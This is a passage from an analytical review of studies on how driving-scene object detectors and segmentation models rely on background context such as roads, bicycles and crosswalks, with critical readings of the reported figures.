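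With mask pooling, the ResNet-50 detector scored 59.8 on random backgrounds instead of 43.1, and the EfficientNet-B0 detector scored 43.8 instead of 9.2. But the method needs ground-truth masks at test time as well as in training, so someone has to outline every road user before the detector runs. These outlines already contain much of the information the detector is supposed to produce. Mask pooling would therefore be expected to help on unedited Cityscapes streets too, and it raises the ResNet-50 detector's score there from 65.4 to 73.6.

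The masks also have to be accurate. When Son and colleagues enlarged them by about 10%, the score on unedited streets fell from 73.6 to 65.6, the same as without masks. Shrinking them by 10% lowered the score to 64.0, and by 20% to 49.0. Son and colleagues acknowledge the circularity, which they call a "chicken-or-egg" problem. They suggest a general segmentation model as one source of masks, but note that no such source is free of errors.

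Even with perfect outlines, the ResNet-50 detector lost 19% of its mAP50 on random backgrounds. Keeping road users and background apart at this one early stage does not remove this remaining loss, whatever its cause.

### Pedestrians, riders, bicycles and cars

For individual classes, Son and colleagues report a hierarchical F1 score, which adapts F1 to classes that form a hierarchy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.72. The scores below are averages over several changes to the background.

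| Average hierarchical F1, Cityscapes | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with mask pooling | EfficientNet-B0 | EfficientNet-B0 with mask pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Rider | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Bicycle | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Car | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Without matching scores for the unchanged street, we can't tell from the EfficientNet-B0 column whether the detector relies on the street to find pedestrians and bicycles but not cars. Pedestrians might score 0.43 because the street is gone, or because they are small and often half hidden and the detector finds them just as poorly on a real street.

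It is also doubtful whether these averages cover the pasted backgrounds. In a separate experiment, Son and colleagues left the image unchanged and multiplied the network's internal values for the background by ten factors, from 0.5 to 2.75 in steps of 0.25. They count 88 comparisons for the eight Cityscapes classes and 30 for the three Virtual KITTI classes, which is eleven and ten per class. These counts fit the ten factors much better than five rounds of random backgrounds. The Virtual KITTI scores also include a 1.14 for trucks, but an F1 score cannot exceed 1, so at least one figure is wrong.

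Comparing the two versions of the same detector is safer. Apart from trains, mask pooling helped the ResNet-50 detector most with people on foot, and it made the detector slightly worse on bicycles and motorcycles. Son and colleagues suggest that some classes may by nature depend more on context. But the EfficientNet-B0 detector gained on bicycles, so the ResNet-50 result may have little to do with bicycles themselves. The mask also treats all road users as one region, so the features of a bicycle can still mix with those of its rider. These results do not measure how much the detectors rely on the street to find a pedestrian or a cyclist.

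### A fixed car and a generator that looks for failures

In *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems* (2025), Zarei, Jutras and colleagues looked for surroundings that would make a detector fail. Zarei and most of the team work at MITRE, an American research organisation. They separated a vehicle from its background with a segmentation model, then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to create a new environment around the unchanged vehicle. They prompted it for realistic scenes with conditions such as fog, rain, snow, night, low sun and dust storms. The vehicles were a white car, a semi truck and a drone.

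The generator starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in many small steps. Zarei and colleagues steer this process with the detector's own errors, using the update

ε′ = ε + α · (∂L/∂z) · (∂z/∂ε).

Here ε is the noise, z is the unfinished picture in the generator's compressed form, L is the detector's loss (which is high when its boxes or labels are wrong), and α sets the step size. The two derivatives together give the direction in which a small change in the noise would increase the loss most. The update moves the noise in that direction, so the finished background should be harder for the detector than one generated without this update.

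Even so, only 6.58% of the generated images caused a failure. A failure meant that the detector missed the vehicle, misclassified it, or reported something that was not there, so the rate of misses alone can be no higher than 6.58%.

The basis of the figure is unclear. Five failures in 76 images would give exactly this figure, and Zarei and colleagues report similarity measurements for 76 car images. If the figure comes from those images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. But they also examined 81 failing car images in a later test, so they must have had more than 76 images. In the similarity table, the detector's mean confidence in the car was 0.91 and the lowest was 0.58, so either the table leaves out the images where the detector missed the car, or there were none.

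Images in which the detector missed cars tended to have low contrast, with fog or rain, while images that caused no failures often had high contrast and bright green foliage. One common mistake was to call the car a truck when part of the road was visible behind its roof. In the examples shown, the detector still failed after Zarei and colleagues changed the car's colour or turned the scene to winter. As in the seal result, poor visibility seems to have harmed detection more than an unlikely place did.

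There is no failure rate for backgrounds generated without steering, so the steering's contribution cannot be measured. A small step size, or prompts that require realism, might have limited how much the generator could degrade detection.

### Why the results are so different

The loss of a third and the failure rate of 7% do not necessarily contradict each other, because the experiments used different backgrounds and vehicles and counted different things.

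Many of the images made by Zarei and colleagues show the vehicle in the middle of the frame, driving on a road with a roadside and sky, whereas BG-20K composites usually have no road left. In those road images the season and weather change but the type of scene does not, so a detector that had learned to associate cars with roads would not be expected to fail. *SceneCrafter* (2025), which presents a system for editing the weather, time of day and vehicles in driving scenes, reports a result consistent with this explanation. Off-the-shelf detectors rarely missed objects in its generated images, though it gives no count.

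Still, the seal results show that placing objects in arbitrary scenes does not always cause a high failure rate. Offices and cities are as unusual a setting for a seal as a forest is for a parked car, yet the detector missed only 6.4% of the seals overall. The test included only seals that the detector had found confidently in the original pictures, so it began with easy cases, as Zarei and colleagues did with their one prominent car.

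Cityscapes pictures contain many distant pedestrians and half-hidden cyclists, and a small disturbance can decide whether a detector finds them. Son and colleagues (2024) found that suppressing the road harmed the detection of small vehicles most. The share of pictures with a mistake also rises with the number of road users per picture. Suppose a detector fails on each road user with a probability of 6.58%, independently of the others. It then fails on 6.58% of pictures with one car, but makes at least one mistake in 1 − 0.9342¹⁰, or 49%, of pictures with ten road users.

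The choice of measure can produce a gap even when the detector behaves identically. Suppose the detector finds all four cars in a scene with a confidence of 0.9 and also returns two false alarms at 0.7. The cars all rank above the false alarms, so AP is 1. If a new background lowers the confidence for the cars to 0.6, both false alarms rank first, precision at full recall is 4/6, and AP with the usual smoothing drops to 0.67. AP has fallen by a third, as it did for the ResNet-50 detector on Cityscapes, although the detector still finds all four cars at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

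Real losses of mAP50 probably reflect both this and genuine misses. Counting misses at a fixed threshold in the composites of Son and colleagues, separately for large and small road users, would be a fairly easy way to measure how much each contributes. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that detectors usually still find large, clearly visible vehicles after a change of background, and that it is unknown whether they still find small pedestrians and cyclists.

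### Replacing the background during training

Other recent work trains models on images with replaced backgrounds. Showing a model the same vehicles in many places should weaken any learned reliance on the street, and unlike mask pooling, this requires no masks after training.

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, tried this on an extreme case. They created synthetic pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. In training, each vehicle type appears in only two settings. For example, sedans and minivans might appear only in urban and highway settings, and SUVs and pickup trucks only in rural and off-road ones. The test swaps the settings between the two pairs, so a model that relied only on the setting would always choose from the wrong pair and score zero.

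An ordinary classifier got 37.9% right, and 9.5% for the worst combination of vehicle and setting. Roder and Schweighofer then trained a small auxiliary network to separate vehicles from backgrounds, filled in the holes, and pasted the vehicles onto randomly chosen backgrounds from the training set. A classifier trained on these composites got 95.3% right, and 87.2% for the worst combination. The original pictures therefore contained the information needed to tell the vehicles apart, but the ordinary classifier had not used it properly.

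The experiment tested a classifier that chooses among four labels rather than a detector that searches a street scene. The link between vehicle and setting was also perfect in training, whereas Cityscapes contains people on the road and cars beside trees. The experiment shows how severe background dependence can get and that new backgrounds can cure it, but it doesn't measure the problem's severity in an ordinary driving system.

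Röhrich, Gleißner and colleagues (2026), in *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest*, used images of real streets. Their models label every pixel, and the score is the mean IoU over all classes. A model trained on a tenth of the Cityscapes training images scored 69.6. Adding copies in which a generator had repainted the whole background behind the road users raised the score only to 70.3, and the gain on BDD100K was 0.1.

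Röhrich and colleagues did better by keeping whatever the model was most unsure about, road user or not, and repainting everything else. The model learned only from the kept pixels, so the new surroundings served only as context. One round gave 71.7, and three rounds gave 72.2. To check whether the new surroundings mattered, they also trained a model on the same uncertain regions in their original surroundings. It reached 70.1, so the repainting accounts for most of the gain. In that comparison, trucks improved the most of the three rare vehicle classes, from 71.5 to 77.8, followed by buses, from 63.7 to 68.0.

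All these scores come from ordinary validation streets, where buses and pedestrians are in their usual places and a model that relies on the street seldom scores lower for it. Models with small gains there could be much better at finding road users in unusual places, or no better at all. Testing the same models on road users in front of BG-20K backgrounds would show whether they had improved.

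## What is lost when roads, sidewalks or nearby objects are removed?

Replacing a whole background removes the road, the buildings and the sky together, so we can't tell from a lower score which of them the detector relied on. Removing one thing at a time can narrow this down. Shetty and colleagues erased single objects, such as a car. Son and colleagues suppressed single surfaces, such as the road, a year before they replaced whole backgrounds.

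### Erasing the cars from a street

Shetty and colleagues tested UperNet, a semantic segmentation model, which labels every pixel in an image. They used pictures from ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes with 140 labelled classes. To remove an object, they widened its annotated outline by a few pixels, blanked out everything inside and filled the hole with an inpainting network. This network got no feedback from UperNet, so it could not learn to cause errors in UperNet's output.

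To measure how much the sidewalk depends on cars, the researchers segmented each picture with the car and without it, and compared both results with the annotators' labels. If the IoU for the sidewalk falls from 0.70 to 0.45, for example, it has changed by 0.25. A picture counts as affected if the change is at least as large as a threshold α. The measure, AR, is the share of affected pictures:

AR(sidewalk, car) = (images where |IoU with car − IoU without car| ≥ α) / (images that contain both a sidewalk and a car).

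Removing cars affected the model's labelling of the road in 21% of pictures and of the sidewalk in 22%. In one scene with no sidewalk, the model labelled part of the picture as sidewalk after the car was removed. Shetty and colleagues conclude that the model often uses cars to tell the two surfaces apart. This is plausible, since both are flat and grey, and cars are mostly on the road.

Some dependences on context are harmless. Removing a plant affected the segmentation of its pot in 50% of pictures, often because an empty pot looks like a trash can. Most pairs of classes showed little effect. The researchers take this as evidence that the inpainting did not cause the effects they found, since traces of editing ought to disturb every class.

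The 21% is hard to interpret without α, and Shetty and colleagues do not state its value. If α were 0.05, the figure would include many small changes along the kerb. If it were 0.5, the model would be losing most of the road in a fifth of pictures. AR also counts improvements. Most average changes were for the worse, but removing an armchair, for instance, improved the labelling of chairs and sofas.

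A segmentation model also fails differently from a detector, because it mislabels regions, whereas a detector can miss a car altogether. This experiment also reverses the roles in a transplant, since the car is the context and the ground is the target. The result therefore doesn't show that a detector misses cars when there is no road. It suggests that a driving system with a model like this one, from 2018, would be less certain where the road ends on an empty street than on a busy one.

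### Photographs that never contained the neighbour

Comparing unedited pictures avoids the inpainting problem. Shetty and colleagues divided 407 validation pictures into 258 with cars and 149 without. Sidewalk IoU was 0.67 with cars and 0.40 without, and road IoU was 0.86 with cars and 0.68 without.

These differences are much larger than one might expect from an AR of about a fifth, but the two groups of pictures show different places. A picture without cars may show a courtyard or a garden path, where the boundary between road and sidewalk is less clear for anyone. A second model, which the researchers trained on pictures with objects erased, was less sensitive to the removal of cars. It scored 0.65 on sidewalks in pictures with cars and 0.46 in pictures without them, so the gap shrank from 0.27 to 0.19. Reliance on cars probably explains part of the original gap, and the rest could come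 from either the remaining reliance or harder scenes.

In another test, they trained a model to label only cars, roads and sidewalks, using 3,317 pictures with at least two of these classes. On pictures with only one of the classes, it scored 0.52, compared with 0.67 for a model trained on all of about 5,000 pictures. Some of that loss must come from having fewer training pictures, because the score on pictures with two or more classes also fell, from 0.80 to 0.71. The extra loss on pictures with only one class is about 0.07. This figure is uncertain, because in the same comparison a model trained with erased objects unexpectedly did better on the smaller training set than on the full one.

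In *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection*, Vonder Haar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) compared a detector's performance on different sets of unedited photographs. They collected 394 pictures of emergency vehicles from Google Images and used them to adapt YOLOv8, a popular detector, to six classes, including police vehicles, fire vehicles and tow trucks. They made four test sets of 43 pictures each, with the same mix of vehicle classes. One set was random. In the other three, every picture contained, respectively, at least one person, at least one building, or both.

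| Test set | Vehicles correctly detected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34 of 54 | 63.0% |
| With people | 25 of 45 | 55.6% |
| With buildings | 40 of 48 | 83.3% |
| With people and buildings | 38 of 58 | 65.5% |

Vonder Haar and colleagues conclude that buildings contributed a lot to the detector's success. The 20-point difference between the ordinary set and the set with buildings is fairly unlikely to be chance. If the sets were equally difficult and the vehicles were independent, a gap that large would occur about one time in fifty with these counts.

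There is little reason to think that the sets of pictures were equally difficult, however. A picture with a building may well show a single fire engine parked in full view in front of its station. The set with both people and buildings has more vehicles per picture, so more of them may overlap. Accuracy on it is almost the same as on the ordinary set, and if buildings added 20 points, it would be odd for a few people to cancel nearly all of that gain. The ordinary set also includes pictures with buildings, since the researchers chose buildings because they were so common in the training pictures. Erasing the buildings behind the same 48 vehicles would be a much better test.

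### Removing the road from under a vehicle

Son and colleagues kept the vehicles the same. They trained a detector from the Detectron2 framework on street images from Cityscapes, whose annotations mark which pixels are road. They then hid the road from the detector by setting the network's internal values for the road to zero, leaving the photograph unchanged.

They summarise the effect for each pair of road user and surface in a drop rate:

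drop rate = (objects detected at first / all annotated objects) − (objects still detected after removal / all annotated objects).

In Cityscapes, the detector found 76% of the cars with the road present and 65% after the road was removed, a drop rate of 0.11. It therefore lost about one in seven of the cars it had found. That is a serious loss for a driving system, but the detector did not need the road to find most cars.

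The effect looks much larger in an example from CARLA, a driving simulator. YOLOv8 correctly detected three of the four vehicles in a picture, but only one after the researchers masked the road. They infer that the network may have learned to associate vehicles with roads. However, this is a single illustrative picture, and blacking out the road also adds a large shape with hard edges. The drop rate of 0.11 is a better guide to the usual size of the effect.

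In Virtual KITTI, the computer-rendered drives, the dependence was weak. The highest drop rate for cars was 0.03, for the removal of buildings, and the rate for removing the road was even lower. Yet replacing the whole Virtual KITTI background noticeably harmed detection in the later study. Redundancy could contribute to this gap, along with the different scoring and the distracting new textures. Suppose a detector can find a blurry car as long as either the road or the buildings are visible. It would still find the car if only one were removed, but would miss it if both were. Drop rates for single surfaces can therefore understate how much a detector depends on its surroundings as a whole.

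Son and colleagues also report a normalised drop rate, which shows which surface matters most to a class but can make a tiny effect look strong. For buses in the KITTI street images, the normalised rates are 0.67 for sky and 0.33 for vegetation, while the plain drop rates are 0.11 and 0.05. The dataset has only 19 buses, so those plain rates correspond to two buses and one bus. The highest drop rate they discuss, 0.44 for trains when vegetation is removed, is eight of 18 trains.

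Across datasets, the strongest associations were often with whatever covered most of the picture, which was road in Cityscapes and CARLA and vegetation in KITTI. This fits the paper's hypothesis that networks learn such large surfaces first, but removing a bigger surface also does more damage to the picture, whatever the detector has learned about it. Separating the two explanations would require removing equal areas of road, vegetation and sky.

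### Small vehicles lose the most

Son and colleagues found that suppressing the road caused a much larger loss of information than suppressing the sky, especially for small vehicles. They calculated the loss for each vehicle as −log(1 − ΔD), where ΔD is the drop in performance on a scale from 0 to 1, and plotted it against the area of the vehicle's box. This measure emphasises near-total failures. With the natural logarithm, a drop of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a drop of 0.9 gives 2.3.

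As with the faint road users in fog, the detector may be using the road to make up for missing detail, but the method itself could also produce this pattern. The network's internal map is coarser than the image, so each of its cells covers several pixels, and the cells along a car's outline contain both car and road. Suppose each cell covers 4 by 4 pixels. A car of 20 by 16 pixels then fills 20 cells, 14 of them along the outline. A car of 200 by 160 pixels fills 2,000 cells, with 176, or 9%, along the outline. Setting road cells to zero can therefore remove some of the car's own features, and a small car can lose a larger share of them. The road usually touches only the lower part of a car, so only some of these outline cells would be affected. The sky touches most cars even less, which could explain part of the difference between road and sky without any learned association.

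Evidence from image retrieval makes it more likely that detectors really do depend on context. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) tests ten networks that search a collection for pictures matching a query object. All ten performed worse when everything outside the object was removed. They kept only 4 to 33% of their original performance for the smallest third of objects, and 47 to 98% for the largest third. Removing the context broke between 4 and 52 times as many searches as it fixed. Retrieval can use the surroundings to recognise the place, which a detector doesn't need to do, so these percentages don't show how many distant cars a detector would miss.

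### Riders and their bicycles

For some road users, a nearby object determines the label. Cityscapes has separate classes for "person" and "rider", and it also labels bicycles separately, so the bicycle is part of the rider's context. In *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019) investigated how much the label "rider" depends on the bicycle.

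Their method starts by removing everything except the object. Suppose a segmentation model labels a cyclist "rider" with a confidence of 0.9, and the confidence falls to 0.5 when a constant colour replaces the surroundings, bicycle included. An optimiser then looks for the smallest part of the surroundings that restores the 0.9. It does this by choosing a mask M, which says how much of each region to restore, so as to minimise

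λ · (total of M) + (average confidence still missing inside the object).

The first term penalises restoring more than necessary, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If restoring the bicycle is enough, the mask will cover the bicycle and leave out the trees.

Hoyer and colleagues tested this on artificial pictures of digits in which they had tied one digit to a background texture in one half of the picture. More than 90% of the restored context was in the correct half. Three gradient-based methods did about as well as guessing.

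They then used the 500 validation pictures of Cityscapes and added up which classes the restored context contained.

| True class → label given | Bicycle | Building | Road | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider → "rider" | 22% | 11% | 17% | 2% |
| Rider → "person" | 10% | 24% | 13% | 11% |
| Person → "person" | 3% | 22% | 12% | 5% |
| Person → "rider" | 18% | 13% | 9% | 15% |

The bicycle's share follows the model's label more closely than the person's true class. It is 22% when the model correctly labels someone a rider and 18% when it mislabels a pedestrian as one. In one picture, the model labelled the head, shoulders and arms of a pedestrian with a stroller as "rider". The context that contributed to that label was concentrated on the arms and the stroller's handles, which look a bit like handlebars.

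These percentages are shares of the useful context, so they do not mean that 22% of riders would change label if their bicycles disappeared. The 10% figure for riders labelled "person" could also be low because a parked car hides the bicycle in some of those pictures. Erasing the bicycle under each rider and counting the changed labels would measure the effect of removal directly, but Hoyer and colleagues did not do this.

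This dependence is partly reasonable, because someone leaning forward with bent knees might be a cyclist or a runner, and a model needs the bicycle to tell which. Mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian also has a milder result than missing the person, since the vehicle still detects someone, although it may predict that they will move at walking speed.

A model that reports an object only because its usual companion is present is harder to defend. In a separate test, Shetty and colleagues found this behaviour in classifiers, which score whether a class appears anywhere in a picture. They erased the object in one copy of a picture and erased one neighbour at a time in other copies. The copy without the object should always get the lowest score. In 34% of cases, averaged over the 80 classes of COCO, it scored higher than at least one copy that still contained the object. One picture scored 4.67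 for "keyboard" when only the keyboard was erased, but 1.99 when only the monitors were erased.

Most of the worst-affected classes were small objects, such as computer mice, that usually appear with something more conspicuous. Skateboards are similar, since more than 90% of COCO's pictures of them also contain a person. Zebras, elephants and giraffes, which are distinctive enough to recognise alone, were much less affected. In one picture of a small, distant person with a kite, the classifier gave "person" a higher score with the person erased than with the kite erased, even though people appear in so many different settings that one would expect the class to depend fairly little on context.

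Removing context can also correct a label. In an example from Hoyer and colleagues, a model labelled a cow on a road as a horse, apparently because horses are more common on roads than cows in the training pictures. When the researchers removed the surroundings, the model labelled the animal as a cow.

### Training on pictures with parts missing

If a model relies on one object to recognise another because the two always appear together, training it on pictures that show one without the other should help. Shetty and colleagues added pictures with objects erased to UperNet's training data. The share of pictures in which removing another object affected the model's segmentation of the road fell from 21% to 9%, and for the sidewalk it fell from 22% to 14%.

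Erasing randomly chosen objects lowered the average IoU over all ADE20K classes from 0.377 to 0.320, because the inpainting network often had to fill the hole left by a bed or a mountain. But the average rose slightly, to 0.385, when the researchers mostly erased classes that were already easy for the model and also penalised it for still predicting the erased class. Leaving the objects in the picture and only ignoring their labels during training gave 0.354, compared with 0.379 for erasing objects chosen in the same way, so the erasing itself made a difference.

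Son and colleagues trained their detector with random parts of each picture hidden. Its mAP50 rose from 63.2 to 64.2 on Cityscapes and from 51.2 to 53.6 on the foggy version. The drop rates fell, and fewer surfaces were strongly associated with any road user.

A detector trained on thousands of pictures with holes in them will be less affected by a hole where the road used to be, even if it relies on a visible road as much as before. The detector therefore may not have become less dependent on the road. Pictures of cars on grass or in a field would be a fairer test, since nothing is missing from them.

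The drop rates also disagree with the results for replaced backgrounds for ALDI++, the fog-trained detector. By drop rate, it associated objects with their surroundings more strongly than the ordinary detector did, but it lost a smaller share of its mAP50 when the whole background changed. A ranking of detectors by context dependence may therefore depend on how researchers remove the context.

### Crosswalks and lane markings

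No published experiment appears to have removed crosswalks or lane markings from pictures and counted how many pedestrians a detector then misses. Crosswalks seem an obvious choice for such a test, because so many pedestrians in street pictures are on or near them. Cityscapes labels can't be used to remove painted markings separately, because the markings are part of the class "road". Sidewalks have their own label, but Son and colleagues focus on the road when discussing their drop rates, and Shetty and colleagues never removed any ground surface.

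In the nearest experiment, described in *Understanding the Risks of Asphalt Art*, Ma, Enan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the murals that some cities paint on crosswalks interfere with surveillance cameras. They used 514 pictures from a fixed camera at an intersection on Clemson University's campus, and trained YOLOv7 on 360 of them to detect only pedestrians. In the 77 test pictures, they cut out the people and vehicles, covered the three crosswalks with one of nine real designs in the correct perspective, and pasted the people and vehicles back in the same places.

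| Crosswalk | Recall for pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 |
| White stripes on a plain colour (two designs) | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| White stripes on a pattern (two designs) | 0.95 and 0.99 |
| Freeform art (two designs) | 0.71 and 0.92 |
| Bees, birds and rabbits | 0.83, 0.70 and 0.88 |

Changing the colour of the ground under the pedestrians made no difference, but with the worst designs the detector missed almost a third of them. The plain-colour pictures went through the same cutting and pasting, so the pasting alone cannot explain the misses. False alarms made up no more than 3% of the detector's boxes for any of the nine designs.

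The missed pedestrians probably have more to do with camouflage than with the loss of the familiar crosswalk stripes. The two freeform designs both depart from an ordinary crosswalk, yet they had very different effects. Ma and colleagues attribute the losses to conspicuous patterns, animal figures and dense textures. Pedestrians are small in these pictures, and a small figure on top of a painted bird is hard to pick out, much like the seals on rocky beaches.

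All of this detector's training pictures show the same intersection, and the researchers took frames half a second apart, so some test pictures may be nearly identical to training pictures. That similarity would help explain the perfect recall on the unchanged crosswalk, and training on a single intersection could make any new surface more disruptive than it would be for a detector trained on many streets. The recall figures also use the confidence threshold that gave the best F1 for each design, whereas a working camera would normally use one threshold for all designs.

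## Does detection improve as the surroundings become more typical?

A detector that relies on the surroundings should find an object most easily where that object usually appears, and less easily in stranger places. The experiments so far could not test this, because they compared ordinary pictures with ones that had an arbitrary new background or a missing surface. For their *ContextShift* benchmark, Zlotnikov and colleagues scored backgrounds by how well they suit an object, then ran five detectors on COCO objects across the range of scores. The detectors did worst on the least suitable backgrounds, as expected, but they did best in the middle of the range and somewhat worse again at the top.

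### A score for how well an object suits a scene

The score, called compatibility, is the normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) of an object class o and a scene type p:

NPMI(o, p) = log[P(o, p) / (P(o) · P(p))] / (−log P(o, p)).

P(o) is the share of pictures that contain the object, P(p) is the share that show the scene type, and P(o, p) is the share with both. The numerator compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance. Dividing by −log P(o, p) keeps the result between −1 (never together) and 1 (always together), where 0 means they occur together as often as they would by chance.

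Suppose an object appears in 20% of pictures and a scene type in 10%. By chance, 2% of pictures would have both. If 5% do, the ratio is 2.5 and the score is log 2.5 / −log 0.05, or about 0.31. If only 0.5% do, the ratio is 0.25 and the score is about −0.26.

Zlotnikov and colleagues got these shares by running the detector YOLO-World on about 1.8 million pictures from Places365, a collection sorted into 365 scene types, and recording which of COCO's 80 classes it found in each. Pizza scored 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with indoor pubs and −0.18 with zen gardens.

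YOLO-World supplied the counts, so its own dependence on context could distort them. If it tends to miss people on motorways, people and motorways will look less compatible than they are. The scores correlate fairly well (0.68 to 0.78) with scores based on the five tested detectors' own counts, but those detectors could have the same weakness. The score is also coarse, because a pedestrian on the hard shoulder of a motorway gets the same score as one in the middle lane.

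### Single objects on natural backgrounds

For the main test, Zlotnikov and colleagues took 1,079 COCO photographs with one labelled object each and pasted each object onto 30 Places365 backgrounds. The backgrounds contained no detectable objects and ranged from the least to the most compatible with the pasted object.

Misses rose by between 90% (Deformable DETR) and 227% (Faster R-CNN). False alarms fell by 33% to 61%, and the total number of boxes fell by 31% to 44%. Faster R-CNN still kept 89% of its AP, while Deformable DETR, whose misses rose far less, kept only 81%.

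Zlotnikov and colleagues call this pattern suppression, because the detectors mostly lost boxes instead of returning wrong ones. The rise in misses supports this description. The fall in false alarms is weaker evidence, because the new backgrounds had passed a check for detectable objects and the original photographs had not, so one would expect fewer false alarms from the emptier scenery.

A rise of 227% may also be smaller than it sounds. If a detector misses 5 of 100 objects in the original photographs, a 227% rise brings that to about 16. The percentages are also averages along the compatibility scale, not over the composites, so a long stretch of the scale counts heavily even if it contains few composites. In a related analysis of candidates, described below, the most compatible fifth of the composites covers more than half of the scale.

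A control experiment better shows the effect of an arbitrary background. Zlotnikov and colleagues ordered the backgrounds by a deliberately meaningless score, which compares the spelling of phrases such as "a photo of a car in a desert" and "a photo of a car". This is effectively the same as choosing backgrounds at random. Misses rose by 40% to 126%, a large increase but clearly smaller than in the main test.

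The 30 object classes in the main test include person, bicycle, car, motorcycle, bus and truck. Zlotnikov and colleagues don't report results by class, so their averages mix road users with giraffes, sinks and laptops. It is therefore unknown whether an unsuitable background impairs the detection of people as much as the detection of sinks.

They also ran a version with 4,952 photographs and all 80 classes, leaving the other labelled objects in the picture and scoring one randomly chosen object. Misses rose by only 24–72%. Familiar neighbouring objects may have helped, but detectors probably already miss more objects in these busier photographs, so the same number of additional misses is a smaller percentage increase. Ten additional misses per 100 objects are a 200% rise for a detector that missed 5 before, and a 33% rise for one that missed 30.

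### Moving the object, or removing the scenery

The benchmark also includes changes that involve no new scene. The table shows how much misses rose or fell in each test.

| Change in misses (%) | Deformable DETR | D-FINE | Faster R-CNN | RF-DETR | YOLO26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object moved within its picture | +9 | +21 | +41 | +12 | 0 |
| Object rotated | +62 | +87 | +147 | +84 | +87 |
| Object shrunk | +41 | +79 | +168 | +123 | +119 |
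| Object enlarged | −5 | −12 | −7 | −8 | −10 |
| Plain colour as background | +6 | +11 | +43 | +9 | −3 |
| Smooth gradient as background | +6 | +20 | +51 | +11 | +9 |
| Soft noise as background | +24 | +37 | +67 | +23 | +11 |
| Natural background, other objects kept | +27 | +57 | +72 | +51 | +24 |
| Natural background, single object | +90 | +152 | +227 | +184 | +159 |

Moving an object, the mildest of the harmful geometric changes, raised misses by 16% on average. The summary table gives this average a minus sign, but misses rose for four of the five detectors and barely changed for the fifth. The moves covered 5% to 40% of the picture's width or height, in whichever direction had enough free space. Some must have lifted the object off the ground, which Biederman and colleagues would call a violation of Support, while others only shifted it along the ground. The results are not separated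 by direction, so the small average could hide a larger effect for floating objects.

Rotation and shrinking did much more harm, but they also change how the object itself looks. Training data contains few upside-down buses against any background. Performance was worst at rotations of 45 and 90 degrees and partly recovered at 180 degrees, where the object keeps its rough shape. Shrinking removes detail. Enlarging an object also changes its size relative to the scene, yet it made the object slightly easier to detect, which suggests that unusual relative size was not the main problem.

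The plain backgrounds are more informative about context. A single colour removes the whole scene, yet it raised misses by no more than 11% for four of the five detectors. All five missed more objects on natural backgrounds, even when the other objects were kept. The two tests do not score exactly the same objects, but the difference is large for every detector except Faster R-CNN, which still had 43% on plain backgrounds against 72% on natural ones. Detectors seem usually able to find objects without the familiar scene, and much of the harm seems to come from what replaces it. The replacement could mislead the detector about which objects to expect, or it could make the outline harder to pick out, as the extra harm from soft noise suggests.

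### Objects without a candidate

A detector can miss an object because it gives the right box too low a score, or because it returns no suitable box at all. Lowering the confidence threshold can recover the object only in the first case.

Zlotnikov and colleagues therefore counted candidates. An object had a candidate if at least one box overlapped it with an IoU of 0.5 or more and scored at least 0.01, far below the usual threshold of 0.25. They compared each pasted object with the same object in its original photograph, using the pictures in which the other objects stayed. They compared confidence only for objects that had a candidate both before and after the change.

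| Compatibility of the new background | Objects with a candidate | Confidence of surviving candidates |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

Each row covers a fifth of the composites. In the least compatible fifth, 22.5% fewer objects received any candidate, while the confidence of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%. Averaged over all five rows, about 10% fewer objects received any candidate.

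The distribution of scores fits this account. When an object's highest score changed, it usually fell to zero rather than to a middling value. Lowering the threshold to almost nothing recovered some of the missed objects but left a substantial gap. Whatever the cause, someone running a detector could not recover most of these objects by lowering the threshold.

It is less certain that the detectors failed to form candidates while confidence in the remaining ones held up. A box whose score falls from 0.05 to 0.009 counts as a missing candidate, although only its confidence has changed. The confidence comparison also leaves out every object that lost its candidate, and those objects were probably the hardest to detect.

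Suppose a detector gives 78 clear objects a score of 0.98 and 22 faint ones a score of 0.05. A new background then reduces the evidence for all 100 by the same amount in log-odds, the scale on which a network usually adds up evidence before converting it into a score. The clear objects drop to 0.90, and the faint ones drop just below 0.01. The analysis would show 22% fewer objects with a candidate and only 8% less confidence among the remaining objects, even though the background weakened the evidence equally for all of them.

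The real scores may not follow this pattern, and the shortage of mid-range scores is evidence against a gradual weakening. But the analysis covers only the detector's final boxes, so it cannot show where in the network an object was lost.

The contrast is also much weaker in some of the other tests. Shrinking lowered the share of objects with a candidate by 7.7% and confidence by 1.2%, while soft noise lowered them by 8.4% and 6.3%, and plain colours by 2.8% and 3.0%. Small objects were affected most. With soft noise, 22% fewer of them had a candidate.

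### Is it the scene or the texture?

The large loss in the least compatible fifth looks like good evidence that detectors depend on typical surroundings. Each object is its own control, so objects that are always hard to detect cannot explain the loss by themselves.

The backgrounds in this fifth may be cluttered as well as unsuitable, though. A rainforest or a canyon contains very few of COCO's 80 classes, so it has a low compatibility with almost all of them. Such places are also full of leaves, rocks and irregular edges. If they are common in the least compatible fifth, detectors could do badly there because of the clutter. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* shows that a background can be unsuitable without being difficult, since the detector lost harbour seals on beaches and rocks but hardly ever in offices.

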